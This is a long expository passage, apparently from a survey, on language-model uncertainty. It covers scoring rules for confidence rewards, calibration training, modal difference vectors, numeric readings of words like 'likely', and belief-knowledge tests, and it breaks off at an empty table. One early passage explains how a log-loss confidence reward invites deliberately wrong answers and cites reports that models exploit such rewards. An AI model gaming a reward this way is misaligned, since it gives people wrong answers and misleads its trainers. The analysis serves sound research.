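Reinforcement learning can reward a model for its stated confidence as well as its answer, but the form of the reward matters. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is correct and *q* the confidence the model states. The Brier penalty is (*q* − 1)² for a correct answer and *q*² for a wrong one. Its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

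The second term doesn't depend on *q*, so the expected penalty is lowest when *q* = *p*. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If *p* is 0.75, the expected penalty is 0.1875 for stating 0.75 and 0.25 for stating 1. The plain distance between *q* and the outcome is not a proper scoring rule. With that penalty, the expected values would be 0.375 for stating 0.75 and 0.25 for stating 1, so the model would do best to exaggerate.

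*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Damani and colleagues combined the Brier penalty with a point for each correct answer. When *q* = *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right.

Logarithmic loss is also a proper scoring rule, but adding it to the same point for correctness can encourage deliberate mistakes. At *p* = 0.5, an answer with honest confidence scores 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19, while naming an obviously wrong city with a confidence of 0 scores 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer averages 0.25, so the deliberate mistake scores lower. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit some confidence rewards on practical datasets.

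In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a reward of 2*q* − *q*² for correct answers and −*q*² for wrong ones, which is algebraically the same as the combined Brier reward. Training with this reward reduced calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 on factual questions, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The trained model's average Brier penalty was 0.166. A model that always stated 0.358 would also have low calibration error, but its average penalty would be 0.358 × 0.642, or about 0.23, so the trained model's confidence did help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

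In a separate comparison, Guo and colleagues found that asking the untrained model whether its answer was true hardly improved calibration. Rescaling its confidence helped more, but over half of its wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5. After training with the reward, only 3.2% of its wrong answers did.

### A failed experiment and its rescue

Fine-tuning on confidence targets can fail if the examples contain too little doubt. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, preregistered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers to each question set its confidence target, from 5% to 95%. The plan kept only questions on which the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers.

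The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly all the questions the model always got wrong, so most of the remaining targets were 95%, and the model could fit them by stating high confidence every time.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the registered plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. When he shuffled the targets between questions as a control, it was 0.501, so the improvement came from matching confidence to the right questions. The model now gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% almost every time. Its answers were correct 77% of the time at 95% confidence and 22% of the time at 5%. Its confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones quite well but was far from calibrated. Its overall accuracy also dropped, from 57.2% to 49.7%.

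Although the title refers to self-consistency, the targets counted correct answers, so a question on which the model gave the same wrong answer ten times had a target of 5%. The training therefore used information from an answer key that agreement between the answers could not provide. But a probe on the model before this training had already reached an AUROC of 0.837, higher than that of the trained model's statements, so for these questions the original failure was largely in expressing the signal.

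### What a trained marker tracks

Guo and colleagues think a trained marker can express either a signal the model already had or one it acquired in training. At the position where the model states its confidence, training left the overall geometry of the activations almost unchanged, which they take as evidence that training sharpened an existing signal. Training a model to write a special uncertainty marker while reasoning changed the activations in later layers much more, so they argue that the model had built a new internal state.

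The comparison is only suggestive. A confidence signal may occupy only a few of thousands of dimensions, so replacing it might barely change the overall geometry. Later layers could also change because the model now has to write an unfamiliar marker, even if a signal from before training determines when it does so. One test would be to fit a probe before training, remove the probe's direction from the activations after training, and check whether the marker still tracks the model's accuracy.

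Training can also give a marker a new meaning without giving the model a new signal. Guo and colleagues' reward was 5 for a correct answer without the marker, 3.5 for a correct answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the probability of a correct answer is *p*, using the marker pays when

$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

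This resembles the threshold account of "probably", except that the reward's designers chose the threshold. The marker appeared with 38.0% of wrong answers before training and 58.7% after, so many wrong answers still had no marker.

Yax and colleagues offer the best evidence that a trained estimate can mix old and new signals. Their estimate followed accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on more distant ones. Models trained on arithmetic, for example, tracked their accuracy on similar arithmetic but mostly their consistency on science and medicine. Consistency tracking appeared early in training and accuracy tracking later. Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to an outside observer learning which subjects a model is good at. They read these estimates from a probe, so trained words need not behave the same way, but Cacioli's model showed a similar limit.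 Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.774 on new trivia questions but only 0.616 on MMLU, which was not part of its training.

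## Whether models represent possibility apart from how probable a sentence is

The signals discussed so far concern whether a model's answer is right. But people also use "possible" and "impossible" to describe events. For example, chilling a drink with snow is possible, while chilling it with fire is not. To use the words well in this sense, a model has to distinguish possible events from impossible ones.

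A model may seem to represent possibility when it only distinguishes common text from rare text. People hardly ever write about chilling drinks with fire, so a model trained to predict text will give such a sentence a low probability even if it has learned nothing about heat. People also seldom write about chilling drinks with snow, which is possible, so a low probability doesn't show that an event is impossible. Sentence probability also depends on length and on how common the words are, so a short sentence about an impossible event can be more probable than a long one about a possible event.

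### Comparing sentences in pairs

Researchers can remove much of this noise by comparing two sentences made of the same words. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) used pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". On average, five models gave the possible sentence the higher probability in 96% of these pairs. In pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where the second event is unusual but possible, they favoured the more plausible sentence only 78% of the time on average. People's ratings favoured the more plausible sentence in 100% of the first kind of pair and 95% of the second.

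Even the 96% doesn't mean that a probability threshold separates possible events from impossible ones, because when one sentence in a pair had a high probability, the other usually did too. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.95, depending on the model and the type of pair. People's ratings of the two sentences were not positively correlated. The models' probabilities therefore depended largely on which words a sentence contained, and less on who did what to whom.

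Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, made the comparison harder by varying how closely a word fits the topic. One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings. "Doctor" is typical, "patient" and "guest" are unusual but possible, and "medication" and "stamp" are impossible. Of the last four, only "patient" and "medication" fit the topic.

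None of the models did better than chance when the choice was between "guest" and "medication". On average, they gave the impossible sentence the higher probability more than half the time, in both English and Mandarin. Size didn't help, since models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters stayed at or below chance on the English pairs throughout training. All the impossible sentences gave an inanimate thing a role that only a living being can have, so the results might differ for other impossible events, such as chilling a drink with fire.

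These failures don't show that models lack the distinction. A model might represent internally that medication can't discover anything and still predict "medication" because the sentence is about medicine.

### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the distinction in models' activations instead of their sentence probabilities. They sorted events into four modal categories:

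- Chilling a drink using ice is probable, meaning possible and commonplace.
- Chilling a drink using snow is improbable, meaning possible but not commonplace.
- Chilling a drink using fire is impossible because it violates a law of nature, though it might happen in a world with different laws.
- Chilling a drink using yesterday is inconceivable. Yesterday isn't the kind of thing one can use, so the question of whether the event is possible doesn't even arise.

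The sentences came from Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), who asked people to sort them into these categories. People readily told impossible events from inconceivable ones, although they rated both as having almost no chance of happening. Language models tended to give probable sentences the highest probability, followed by improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones. The models' probabilities therefore separated the last two categories, while people's likelihood ratings did not. This suggests that the probability of a sentence reflects more than the probability of the event. The researchers also estimated that sentences in all four categories occur about equally often in large collections of text, so a model couldn't sort them just by how often it had seen them.

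### How a modal difference vector works

To separate probable from impossible events, Lepori and colleagues ran a model on pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as chilling a drink with ice or with fire. For each sentence, they saved the activations *h* at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences over all *n* pairs:

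$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h(\text{probable}_i) - h(\text{impossible}_i)\bigr)$$

Averaging tends to cancel whatever is specific to drinks or cakes and keep what the pairs have in common. The result is a modal difference vector. Lepori and colleagues computed one for each of the six pairs of categories, using whichever layer worked best for classifying held-out sentences.

To classify a new pair, they took the dot product of each sentence's activations with the vector and labelled the sentence with the larger product as the more probable kind. Suppose that activations have only two coordinates and *v* is (2, −1). If a sentence about cleaning a car has activations (3, 1) and one about cleaning a cloud has (2, 2), the products are 5 and 2, so cleaning a car is labelled the more probable event. The method assumes that each pair contains one sentence of each kind, so random guessing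 would be right half the time.

Lepori and colleagues tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They derived the vectors from sentences by Hu, Sosa and Ullman and tested them on sentences from three other collections. One included biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings. The other two contained the kinds of sentences that Kauf and Michaelov had used. Lepori and colleagues class a laptop buying a teacher as inconceivable, whereas the earlier studies called it impossible.

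### Vectors against sentence probabilities

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or outperformed sentence probability on every pair of categories in the test collections, sometimes by a wide margin. They also outperformed random directions and principal components, which are the directions along which a model's activations vary most on ordinary text.

The results on the hardest pairs are the best evidence that the modal difference vectors capture more than sentence probability. When the two sentences contained the same words in a different order, both the vectors and sentence probability worked well. When the choice was between research funded by a traveler and research funded by a microscope, sentence probability was systematically wrong, because "microscope" fits the topic better. The vectors still worked, but so did the principal components. Only the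 modal difference vectors succeeded on both kinds of pair, and success on just one is weak evidence because directions that have nothing special to do with possibility can achieve it.

Only one test collection contained events that are impossible in Lepori and colleagues' sense, so all the evidence on separating impossible from improbable events in new material comes from that collection. No test collection contained both impossible and inconceivable events, so the vector for that distinction was tested only on sentences from the collection used to build it. In that collection, the inconceivable sentences typically contained an abstract noun, as in "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh", while the impossible ones named something concrete, such as a freezer. The vector could therefore partly be detecting abstract nouns.

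The results were mixed for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The vectors did worse than in the larger models, and sentence probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable events. Lepori and colleagues describe this as a qualitative difference between smaller and larger models. But four of the six smaller models were versions of GPT-2, which is much older than the others, so differences in training may have contributed.

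### The order in which the distinctions appear

Larger models distinguished more of the categories. Models first separated inconceivable events from all the others, then probable from impossible events, then probable from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. The order was the same across the layers of a model and over the training of OLMo 2 7B. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones.

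This order doesn't show that models represent possibility separately from probability, because a single scale of strangeness could also produce it. Suppose a model placed all sentences on such a scale, with probable events at 0, improbable ones at 2, impossible ones at 3 and inconceivable ones at 10. If the widest gaps became detectable first, the distinctions would appear in this order. Hu, Sosa and Ullman had already found the same order in sentence probabilities during training, although they saw little change with model size.

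Other results fit a single scale less well. Lepori and colleagues compared the positions of sentences along three of the vectors with people's ratings of them. Position along the probable–improbable vector correlated mainly with how likely people thought the events were. Position along the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated mainly with how easy the sentences were to picture and how much they brought physical objects or places to mind. The two vectors therefore seem to track different properties, though a vector that detected abstract nouns would likely show the second correlation too.

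### Where people disagree

People sometimes disagree about whether an event is possible. In one study, about half of the adults thought someone could stay awake for five days. Lepori and colleagues tested whether a sentence's position along the same three vectors could predict how people's answers would divide. They fitted a logistic regression to all the sentences but one, predicted the answers for that one, and repeated this for every sentence. The table gives examples from Gemma 2 9B.

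| Event | People who said "possible" | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability hardly distinguished five hours from five years, while the vectors put the three durations in the right order. Over whole datasets, the vectors also predicted people's answers, and which sentences people would disagree about, better than sentence probability did.

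This test also avoids a limitation of the pairwise method, which only ranks two sentences and can't determine whether either describes a possible event. Each prediction here used the activations for a single sentence. The comparison slightly favours the vectors, because they supply three numbers per sentence while sentence probability supplies one. However, three random directions, which also supply three numbers, did worse than the vectors too. The regression learned from people's answers how to combine the numbers, so its success shows that the activations contain the information but doesn't show that the model would give the same answers if asked.

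### Steering towards the impossible

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect what models write by adding them to the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B while the models completed 30 sentence openings. They measured the probability that the unsteered model assigned to each completion. Steering towards improbable events made the completions less probable, steering towards impossible events lowered their probability further, and steering towards inconceivable events lowered it the most.

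They call this evidence preliminary, and the measure is weak for this purpose. It judges the completions by the probability of the text, but the vectors were supposed to capture something beyond that. Any vector that disrupts a model more will lead it to write less probable text, and they compared steering only with no steering, not with random vectors of the same length.

The sample completions are more informative but uneven. Gemma normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with words such as "spoon". When it was steered towards the impossible, its completions included "song" and "video game". But its supposedly impossible completions for measuring furniture included "laser" and "camera", which are both usable. Llama's supposedly inconceivable ways to hit a ball included "hammer" and "bat", which are both conceivable.

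### From kinds of events to words

None of these experiments required a model to use the word "possible" or "impossible". One way to test whether the vector affects how a model uses these words would be to ask it "Is it possible to chill a drink using snow?" while steering it along the improbable–impossible vector. If its answer changed from "yes" to "no" while its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, the model's use of "possible" would depend on the distinction that the vector captures. No published study seems to have done this.

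Models don't always use such information when asked about it, so the connection can't be taken for granted. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested three families of 7-billion-parameter models on pairs like those with the teacher and the nanny. The Falcon and MPT models gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability in 71% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of pair. But when asked in words about plausibility, these models did no better than chance with any prompt. An instruction-tuned Mistral model was right 84% of the time on the nanny pairs with one prompt, but only 50% with another. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may well answer such questions better.

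Even if a link between the vectors and "possible" were proven, we would learn little about "possibly Canberra", because the vectors concern what could happen in the world, not what the available information leaves open. They may not help at all with a question about Australia's capital, because being a capital would be ordinary for either Canberra or Sydney.

### Impossible in mathematics and logic

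The work that comes closest to linking an internal signal of impossibility to what a model writes is in mathematics and programming. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied questions that have no valid answer under formal rules. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined because calculating it means dividing by zero. Models often answer such questions anyway, such as by giving 0 for this cotangent.

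Du and Hu looked for a direction in the activations that separates impossible questions from similar ones with valid answers. They first removed the 100 directions along which the activations for answerable questions varied most, since these mostly reflect features such as topic and format. They then took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question, much as Lepori and colleagues did. This direction separated new questions with an average AUROC of 0.94 across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The signal was present before the models wrote anything.

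Steering with the direction can also change a model's answers. Adding it made Mistral 7B treat some valid questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer some impossible questions that it had previously recognised as invalid. These changes were 33 to 44 percentage points more frequent than with a random direction. The effects were less consistent in three other models, and in Qwen3 14B neither adding nor subtracting the direction worked on mathematics. Du and Hu relied largely on language models to label the answers.

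Phrases such as "I cannot" hardly became more frequent, so the direction doesn't simply make a model use the vocabulary of refusal. Du and Hu didn't test the words "possible" and "impossible", but their experiment is more relevant to the question about words than the one by Lepori and colleagues, because it measured whether the model rejected a question as invalid. It also concerns a stricter kind of impossibility, since no change in the laws of nature would give the cotangent of −540° a value, whereas a drink might cool over a fire if those laws were different.

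Logical contradictions are impossible in this strict sense too. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B to assign one of four labels to each of 85 statements, including contradictions, paradoxes and coherent controls. One contradiction describes an object as entirely red and not red at the same time and in the same respect, and its control says the object is red on one side only. The model chose the expected label 55% of the time. It labeled 58 of the statements paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones.

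A probe separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two groups) of 0.79, compared with at most 0.54 for classifiers that used only the statements' length or wording. But every coherent statement was a control written to resemble an incoherent one, so the probe may have detected some other feature of the controls. Another probe used the model's activations to predict whether the model would go on to call a statement coherent. Its balanced accuracy was 0.92, but the model used the label "coherent" only 12 times. Lee did not intervene on the activations, and concludes that the results establish neither a single concept of impossibility nor a causal mechanism.

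A claim is necessary if its negation is impossible, so work on impossibility bears indirectly on necessity. But no study seems to have looked for a representation of necessity itself, or tested what "necessarily" tracks in a model. The research on "must" tests which inferences models accept, not which features of their activations the word depends on. Lepori and colleagues' four categories don't isolate necessity either, because a probable event need not be a necessary one.

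Sentence probability would be an especially poor guide to necessity because, as Kauf, Lenci and colleagues note, people tend to write about what is new or unusual, not what everyone knows. "The bachelor was unmarried" is necessarily true, but "The bachelor was rich" may well be more probable. Researchers could build a vector from pairs like this and test it on arithmetic. If the vector only separated trivial remarks from informative ones, it should fail on necessary truths that are not obvious, such as equations that give the product of two large numbers.

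## What numbers models and people attach to probability words

When a model writes "probably", users see only the word and have to judge how much confidence it stands for. Tests of inference don't show how high a probability the word requires. A more direct method is to ask people, and now models, to translate such words into percentages.

### A scale for intelligence reports

In March 1951, an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher odds than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their figures ranged from about 20% to 80%.

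Kent and a colleague drew up a scale with five levels: almost certain (93%, give or take 6), probable (75%, give or take 12), chances about even (50%, give or take 10), probably not (30%, give or take 10) and almost certainly not (7%, give or take 5). They treated "likely" and "we believe" as synonyms of "probable". Colleagues opposed the scale, and Kent gave up trying to make it standard.

Two surveys asked people how they read these words. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what percentage each expression conveyed. He counted the answers for an expression as a consensus if at least 70% of them were within 10 percentage points of the most frequent one. In *Perception of Probability Words*, Fagen-Ulmschneider (2019) asked 123 people online, mostly undergraduates, similar questions.

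| Expression | Kent's scale | Analysts' most frequent answer | Analysts within 10 points of it | Median in the 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain(ly) | 93% | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| highly likely | 93% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| probably | 75% | 75% | 90% | 70% |
| likely | 75% | 70% | 83% | 70% |
| (we) believe | 75% | 70% | 55% | 75% |
| possibly | none | 50% | 53% | not asked |
| unlikely | 30% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

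The typical figures hardly changed between the two surveys. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compared 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that the averages for most of them varied only modestly, though "possible" was an exception.

Individuals can disagree about what a probability word means even when group averages are similar. According to reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person tends to read a word consistently, but one may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave the same expression a higher probability when it described a common event than a rare one. People also gave it a higher probability when the consequences were more severe, with the base rate held constant.

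### Why "possible" has no settled number

Kent refused to give "possible" a number because he wanted to reserve it for events that are neither certain nor impossible, but whose odds analysts can't estimate. He recognised that people also use the word for low odds, such as anything below 40, 30 or 20%. Someone who uses the word in Kent's sense has no reason to prefer one number to another.

Published averages for "possible" differ. Mosteller and Youtz's figures give about 37%, and Ulmer and colleagues report 42%, with a range from 17% to 89%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pools several studies and reports 46%. The most common answer for "possibly" in Wark's study was 50%, but he recorded ranges as their midpoints, so an analyst who thought the word covered everything from 10% to 90% was counted as answering 50%.

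Duan and colleagues' pooled table also includes attitude verbs, with values of 0.90 for "I know it's", 0.67 for "believe" and 0.63 for "I think it's". These values come from a study that used a seven-point scale, which Duan and colleagues converted to run from 0 to 1, so they aren't strictly comparable with percentages that people gave directly. The conversion may explain why "absolutely certain" (0.92) ranks below "certain" (0.96) in the table.

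### Early tests of models

*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022), the first study of these words in language models, tested whether models preferred a fitting word to an unfitting one, without asking them for numbers. For example, after a sentence about a man in a white shirt taking a picture, "It is certain that a man takes a picture" fits and "It is unlikely that a man takes a picture" doesn't. The numbers people attach to the two words always differed by at least 40 points.

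GPT-2 gave the fitting version the higher probability 45.6% of the time, and RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, did so 53.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and two human annotators averaged 89.5%. Fine-tuning on such examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy to 84.4%. The results before fine-tuning are weak evidence about understanding, because hardly anyone who has just described a man taking a picture would add that he is certainly taking one. Both models also had fewer than 130 million parameters.

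*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the percentages that language models gave for 17 expressions in short contexts with the answers of Fagen-Ulmschneider's 123 participants. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's on 11 expressions and GPT-4's on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 percentage points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable" and "unlikely", but the medians matched for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". With only 15 answers per expression from each model, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

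GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts, and GPT-3.5's differed by 65. A common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which may explain much of the difference.

Tang and colleagues also tested how GPT-4 turns numbers into words. In one question, they gave it the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and asked it to choose a phrase for the chance that the next one would be below 99. The options ranged from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". GPT-4 did better than chance on all four measures of consistency, but it often kept the same phrase when the numbers justified a stronger one.

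### Nineteen models, eleven expressions

In August 2026, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic published a much larger comparison, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, which tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several small open-weight models. They gave each model one expression at a time, without a sentence around it, and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model answered ten times per expression. They took the human figures from Mosteller and Youtz.

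On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and gave nearly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at 37. The models also disagreed most with one another on this word.

For the remaining expressions, the models' numbers tended to be somewhat higher than people's. Averaged over each pair of opposites, the difference was about 5 points for "likely" and "unlikely", about 4 points for "probable" and "improbable", and just over 1 point for "very likely" and "very unlikely". People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, because people place "likely" closer to 50 than "unlikely". The models' averages for the same two words add up to 95.7.

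The evidence that negative words such as "unlikely" shift more than positive ones is weak, although the abstract emphasizes this bias. The difference averaged 2.1 points, which was borderline significant, and it was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers. Explaining made most models' answers steadier but also led to some odd mistakes, with GPT-5.4 nano sometimes rating "impossible" at 50 and at least once at 90.

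Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model's translations were consistent in both directions. They gave the model a number, asked for a fitting word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. If a model described 80 as "likely" and then rated "likely" at 72, the error would be 8. The average error was 4.5 for GPT-5.5, 7.1 for GPT-4o, and 27.0 for Mistral 7B. Four models did worse than the expected error of 25 from always answering 50, so their translations would be of little use to a reader.

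All of these results depend on a single wording of the instructions. Models might also assign a different number to a word when it appears in a sentence, as people do.

### Values fitted to a model's own answers

Duan and colleagues told several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, to answer questions using probability expressions from a supplied list, and recorded which answers were correct. They then fitted a value to each expression so that the average value in an answer predicted whether it was correct. If "likely" were the only listed expression in 20 answers, and 14 of them were correct, its best-fitting value would be 0.7, apart from the effect of a correction that pulls the values of similar expressions towards each other.

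The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

| Expression | People | GPT-4o, fitted |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The GPT-4o values may be ranks or rescaled scores, although Duan and colleagues read them as probabilities. In the published comparison, they are all multiples of 1/31 to three decimal places (0.355 is 11/31 and 0.839 is 26/31), and they run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. Fitted probabilities would be unlikely to fall into such even steps. If the values were probabilities, GPT-4o's "very likely" would be weaker than most people's "maybe", and the value of 0 for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o was practically always wrong when it used the word, which is hard to believe.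 If they are ranks or rescaled scores, the gap of 0.498 for "very likely" is not a difference between two probabilities.

In GPT-4o's answers, "I think" was apparently a better sign of correctness than "very likely", although people take "very likely" to be much stronger. When Duan and colleagues used the values people give such expressions to predict which of GPT-4o's answers to a set of school mathematics problems were right, the AUROC was 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Fitted values raised it to about 0.6. The human values worked reasonably well on some other question sets, including SciQ. GPT-4o's wording is therefore related to its accuracy, but the relationship varies too much between subjects for a reader to rely on it.

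### When a model disagrees with the speaker

A model may also have to interpret somebody else's hedge, for example when it summarises a report. Belem, Kelly and colleagues tested this in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), using sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". They asked 94 people and ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3, how probable the speaker considered the statement. Nobody could know whether Maria's boss had two pets, so the answers had to be based on the word "likely". Seven of the ten models matched the typical human answers better than the average individual did.

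Belem and colleagues then used general-knowledge statements that were clearly true or false. If Maria believes it is likely that Lima is the capital of Peru, "likely" should get the same number as it would if she named the wrong city. But the six models they examined most closely gave answers 7.0 points lower on average for false statements than for true ones, a much larger difference than people showed. The models' agreement with the human reference answers also fell by 4.3 points on average when the statements were checkable, compared with 0.9 points for people.

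The gap was 49.5 points for "possible". If "possible" means only that the speaker hasn't ruled something out, it fits a wide range of numbers, and the model can choose among them based on its own view. That is still an error, because the question was about Maria's view.

The bias reappeared on 400 science statements, where nine of the ten models showed a significant gap, the largest being 17.3 points. It also remained when Belem and colleagues used the full range of a model's probable answers instead of only the top one, with gaps of 11.4 points for GPT-4o and 27.9 for ChatGPT. The original study ran these checks on models available in 2024. Petridis and colleagues discuss the finding but didn't retest it, because they presented each expression without a statement that a model could believe or reject.

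The same bias could distort summaries. ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages in which scientists called a conclusion "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are causing climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and autism. Readers of the headlines would not learn that the scientists had expressed the same degree of confidence in both passages. This example is weaker evidence of the bias than the numbers are, since developers may have trained the model to be cautious about false medical claims.

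### Translating a word and using it

A model can use a word consistently and still mislead its readers. Suppose a model writes "very likely" only when it is about 60% confident, and 60% of those answers are correct. Its confidence is well calibrated, but people usually take "very likely" to mean about 85%, so a reader who does will expect 15 wrong answers in every 100 and get 40. Learning what number the model attaches to the phrase is of limited help, because that number often changes from task to task.

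Petridis and colleagues warn of a similar problem with "unlikely". If a model tells a patient that side effects are unlikely and means a higher probability than people usually do, the patient will underestimate the risk. This assumes that the model uses the same scale to choose its words as it does to interpret them. Asking the model what "unlikely" means can't establish this. GPT-4o translated between words and numbers fairly coherently, yet "I think" and "very likely" seem to be in the wrong order in its own answers. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows why researchers need to test both how a model interprets these words and how it uses them.

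Training a model on the human scale is one way to bring the two scales closer. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* takes its hedges from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, and matches each level of the model's confidence to a phrase that people read at roughly that level. This suits the average reader, but not one whose "likely" starts at 75%. Printing the numbers next to the phrase may help such readers. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, included this format in an experiment with 924 participants, using phrases such as "very unlikely (05–20%)". The numbers clarify what the phrase is supposed to mean, but the reader still has to trust that the model chose the right phrase.

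## Whether models keep belief, knowledge and truth apart

When Belem and colleagues asked models how probable Maria considered a statement, the answers partly depended on whether the statement was true, although the question was only about Maria's opinion. The same problem arises more directly with attitude verbs such as "know" and "believe", because "Anna knows that the box is empty" implies that the box is empty, while "Anna believes that the box is empty" does not.

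### What "believes" and "knows" require

Hintikka's logic defines both verbs much as the possible-worlds account defines "must". Let *B*(*w*) be the set of worlds compatible with everything Anna believes in world *w*, and *K*(*w*) the set compatible with everything she knows there. Then:

$$\text{Anna believes } p \text{ at } w \iff p \text{ is true at every world in } B(w)$$

$$\text{Anna knows } p \text{ at } w \iff p \text{ is true at every world in } K(w)$$

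Suppose Anna saw that the box was empty, and Ben put a key in it after she left. The box is empty in every world compatible with her beliefs, so she believes that it is empty. But the box now holds a key, so her belief is false and the actual world isn't one of these worlds. "Anna believes that *p*" therefore doesn't entail *p*. "Know" is factive, meaning that "Anna knows that *p*" does entail *p*, because Hintikka requires *K*(*w*) to include *w* itself, and whatever holds throughout *K*(*w*) then holds at *w*. The usual theory also requires *B*(*w*) to lie within *K*(*w*), so "Anna knows that *p*" entails "Anna believes that *p*". The reverse doesn't hold, since a belief can be false.

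A true belief is not always knowledge. Hofweber and colleagues give the common description of knowledge as true belief that is especially well supported, but Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that even this is not enough. Someone who reads the right time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a true belief and a good reason for it, but she doesn't know the time. So a model could distinguish true beliefs from false ones without separating knowledge from belief.

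Factivity also has an effect that Hintikka's definition doesn't explain. "Anna doesn't know that the box is empty" suggests that the box is empty, although on his definition the sentence is also true if there is a key inside. Linguists say that "know" presupposes the claim that follows it, whereas "Anna doesn't believe that the box is empty" doesn't presuppose that the box is empty.

Saying that someone "thinks" or "believes" something may hint that it is false. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, cite Emmanuel Chemla's proposal that "John thinks that A" can weakly imply that A is false. A listener may reason that a speaker who took A for granted would have said "knows". This is only a hint, because the speaker can add "and he's right" without contradiction.

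### False beliefs in the first person

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced KaBLE, the best-known test of these distinctions. They built its 13,000 questions, divided into 13 tasks, from 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history and medicine, half of them true and half altered to be false. Some questions ask whether a statement is true. Others state that somebody believes it and ask whether that person does. The answer to "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" should be "yes" whether or not X is true.

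*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final study in November 2025, with results for 24 models. The averages in the table come from Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025).

| | Models older than GPT-4o | GPT-4o (May 2024) and newer |
|---|---|---|
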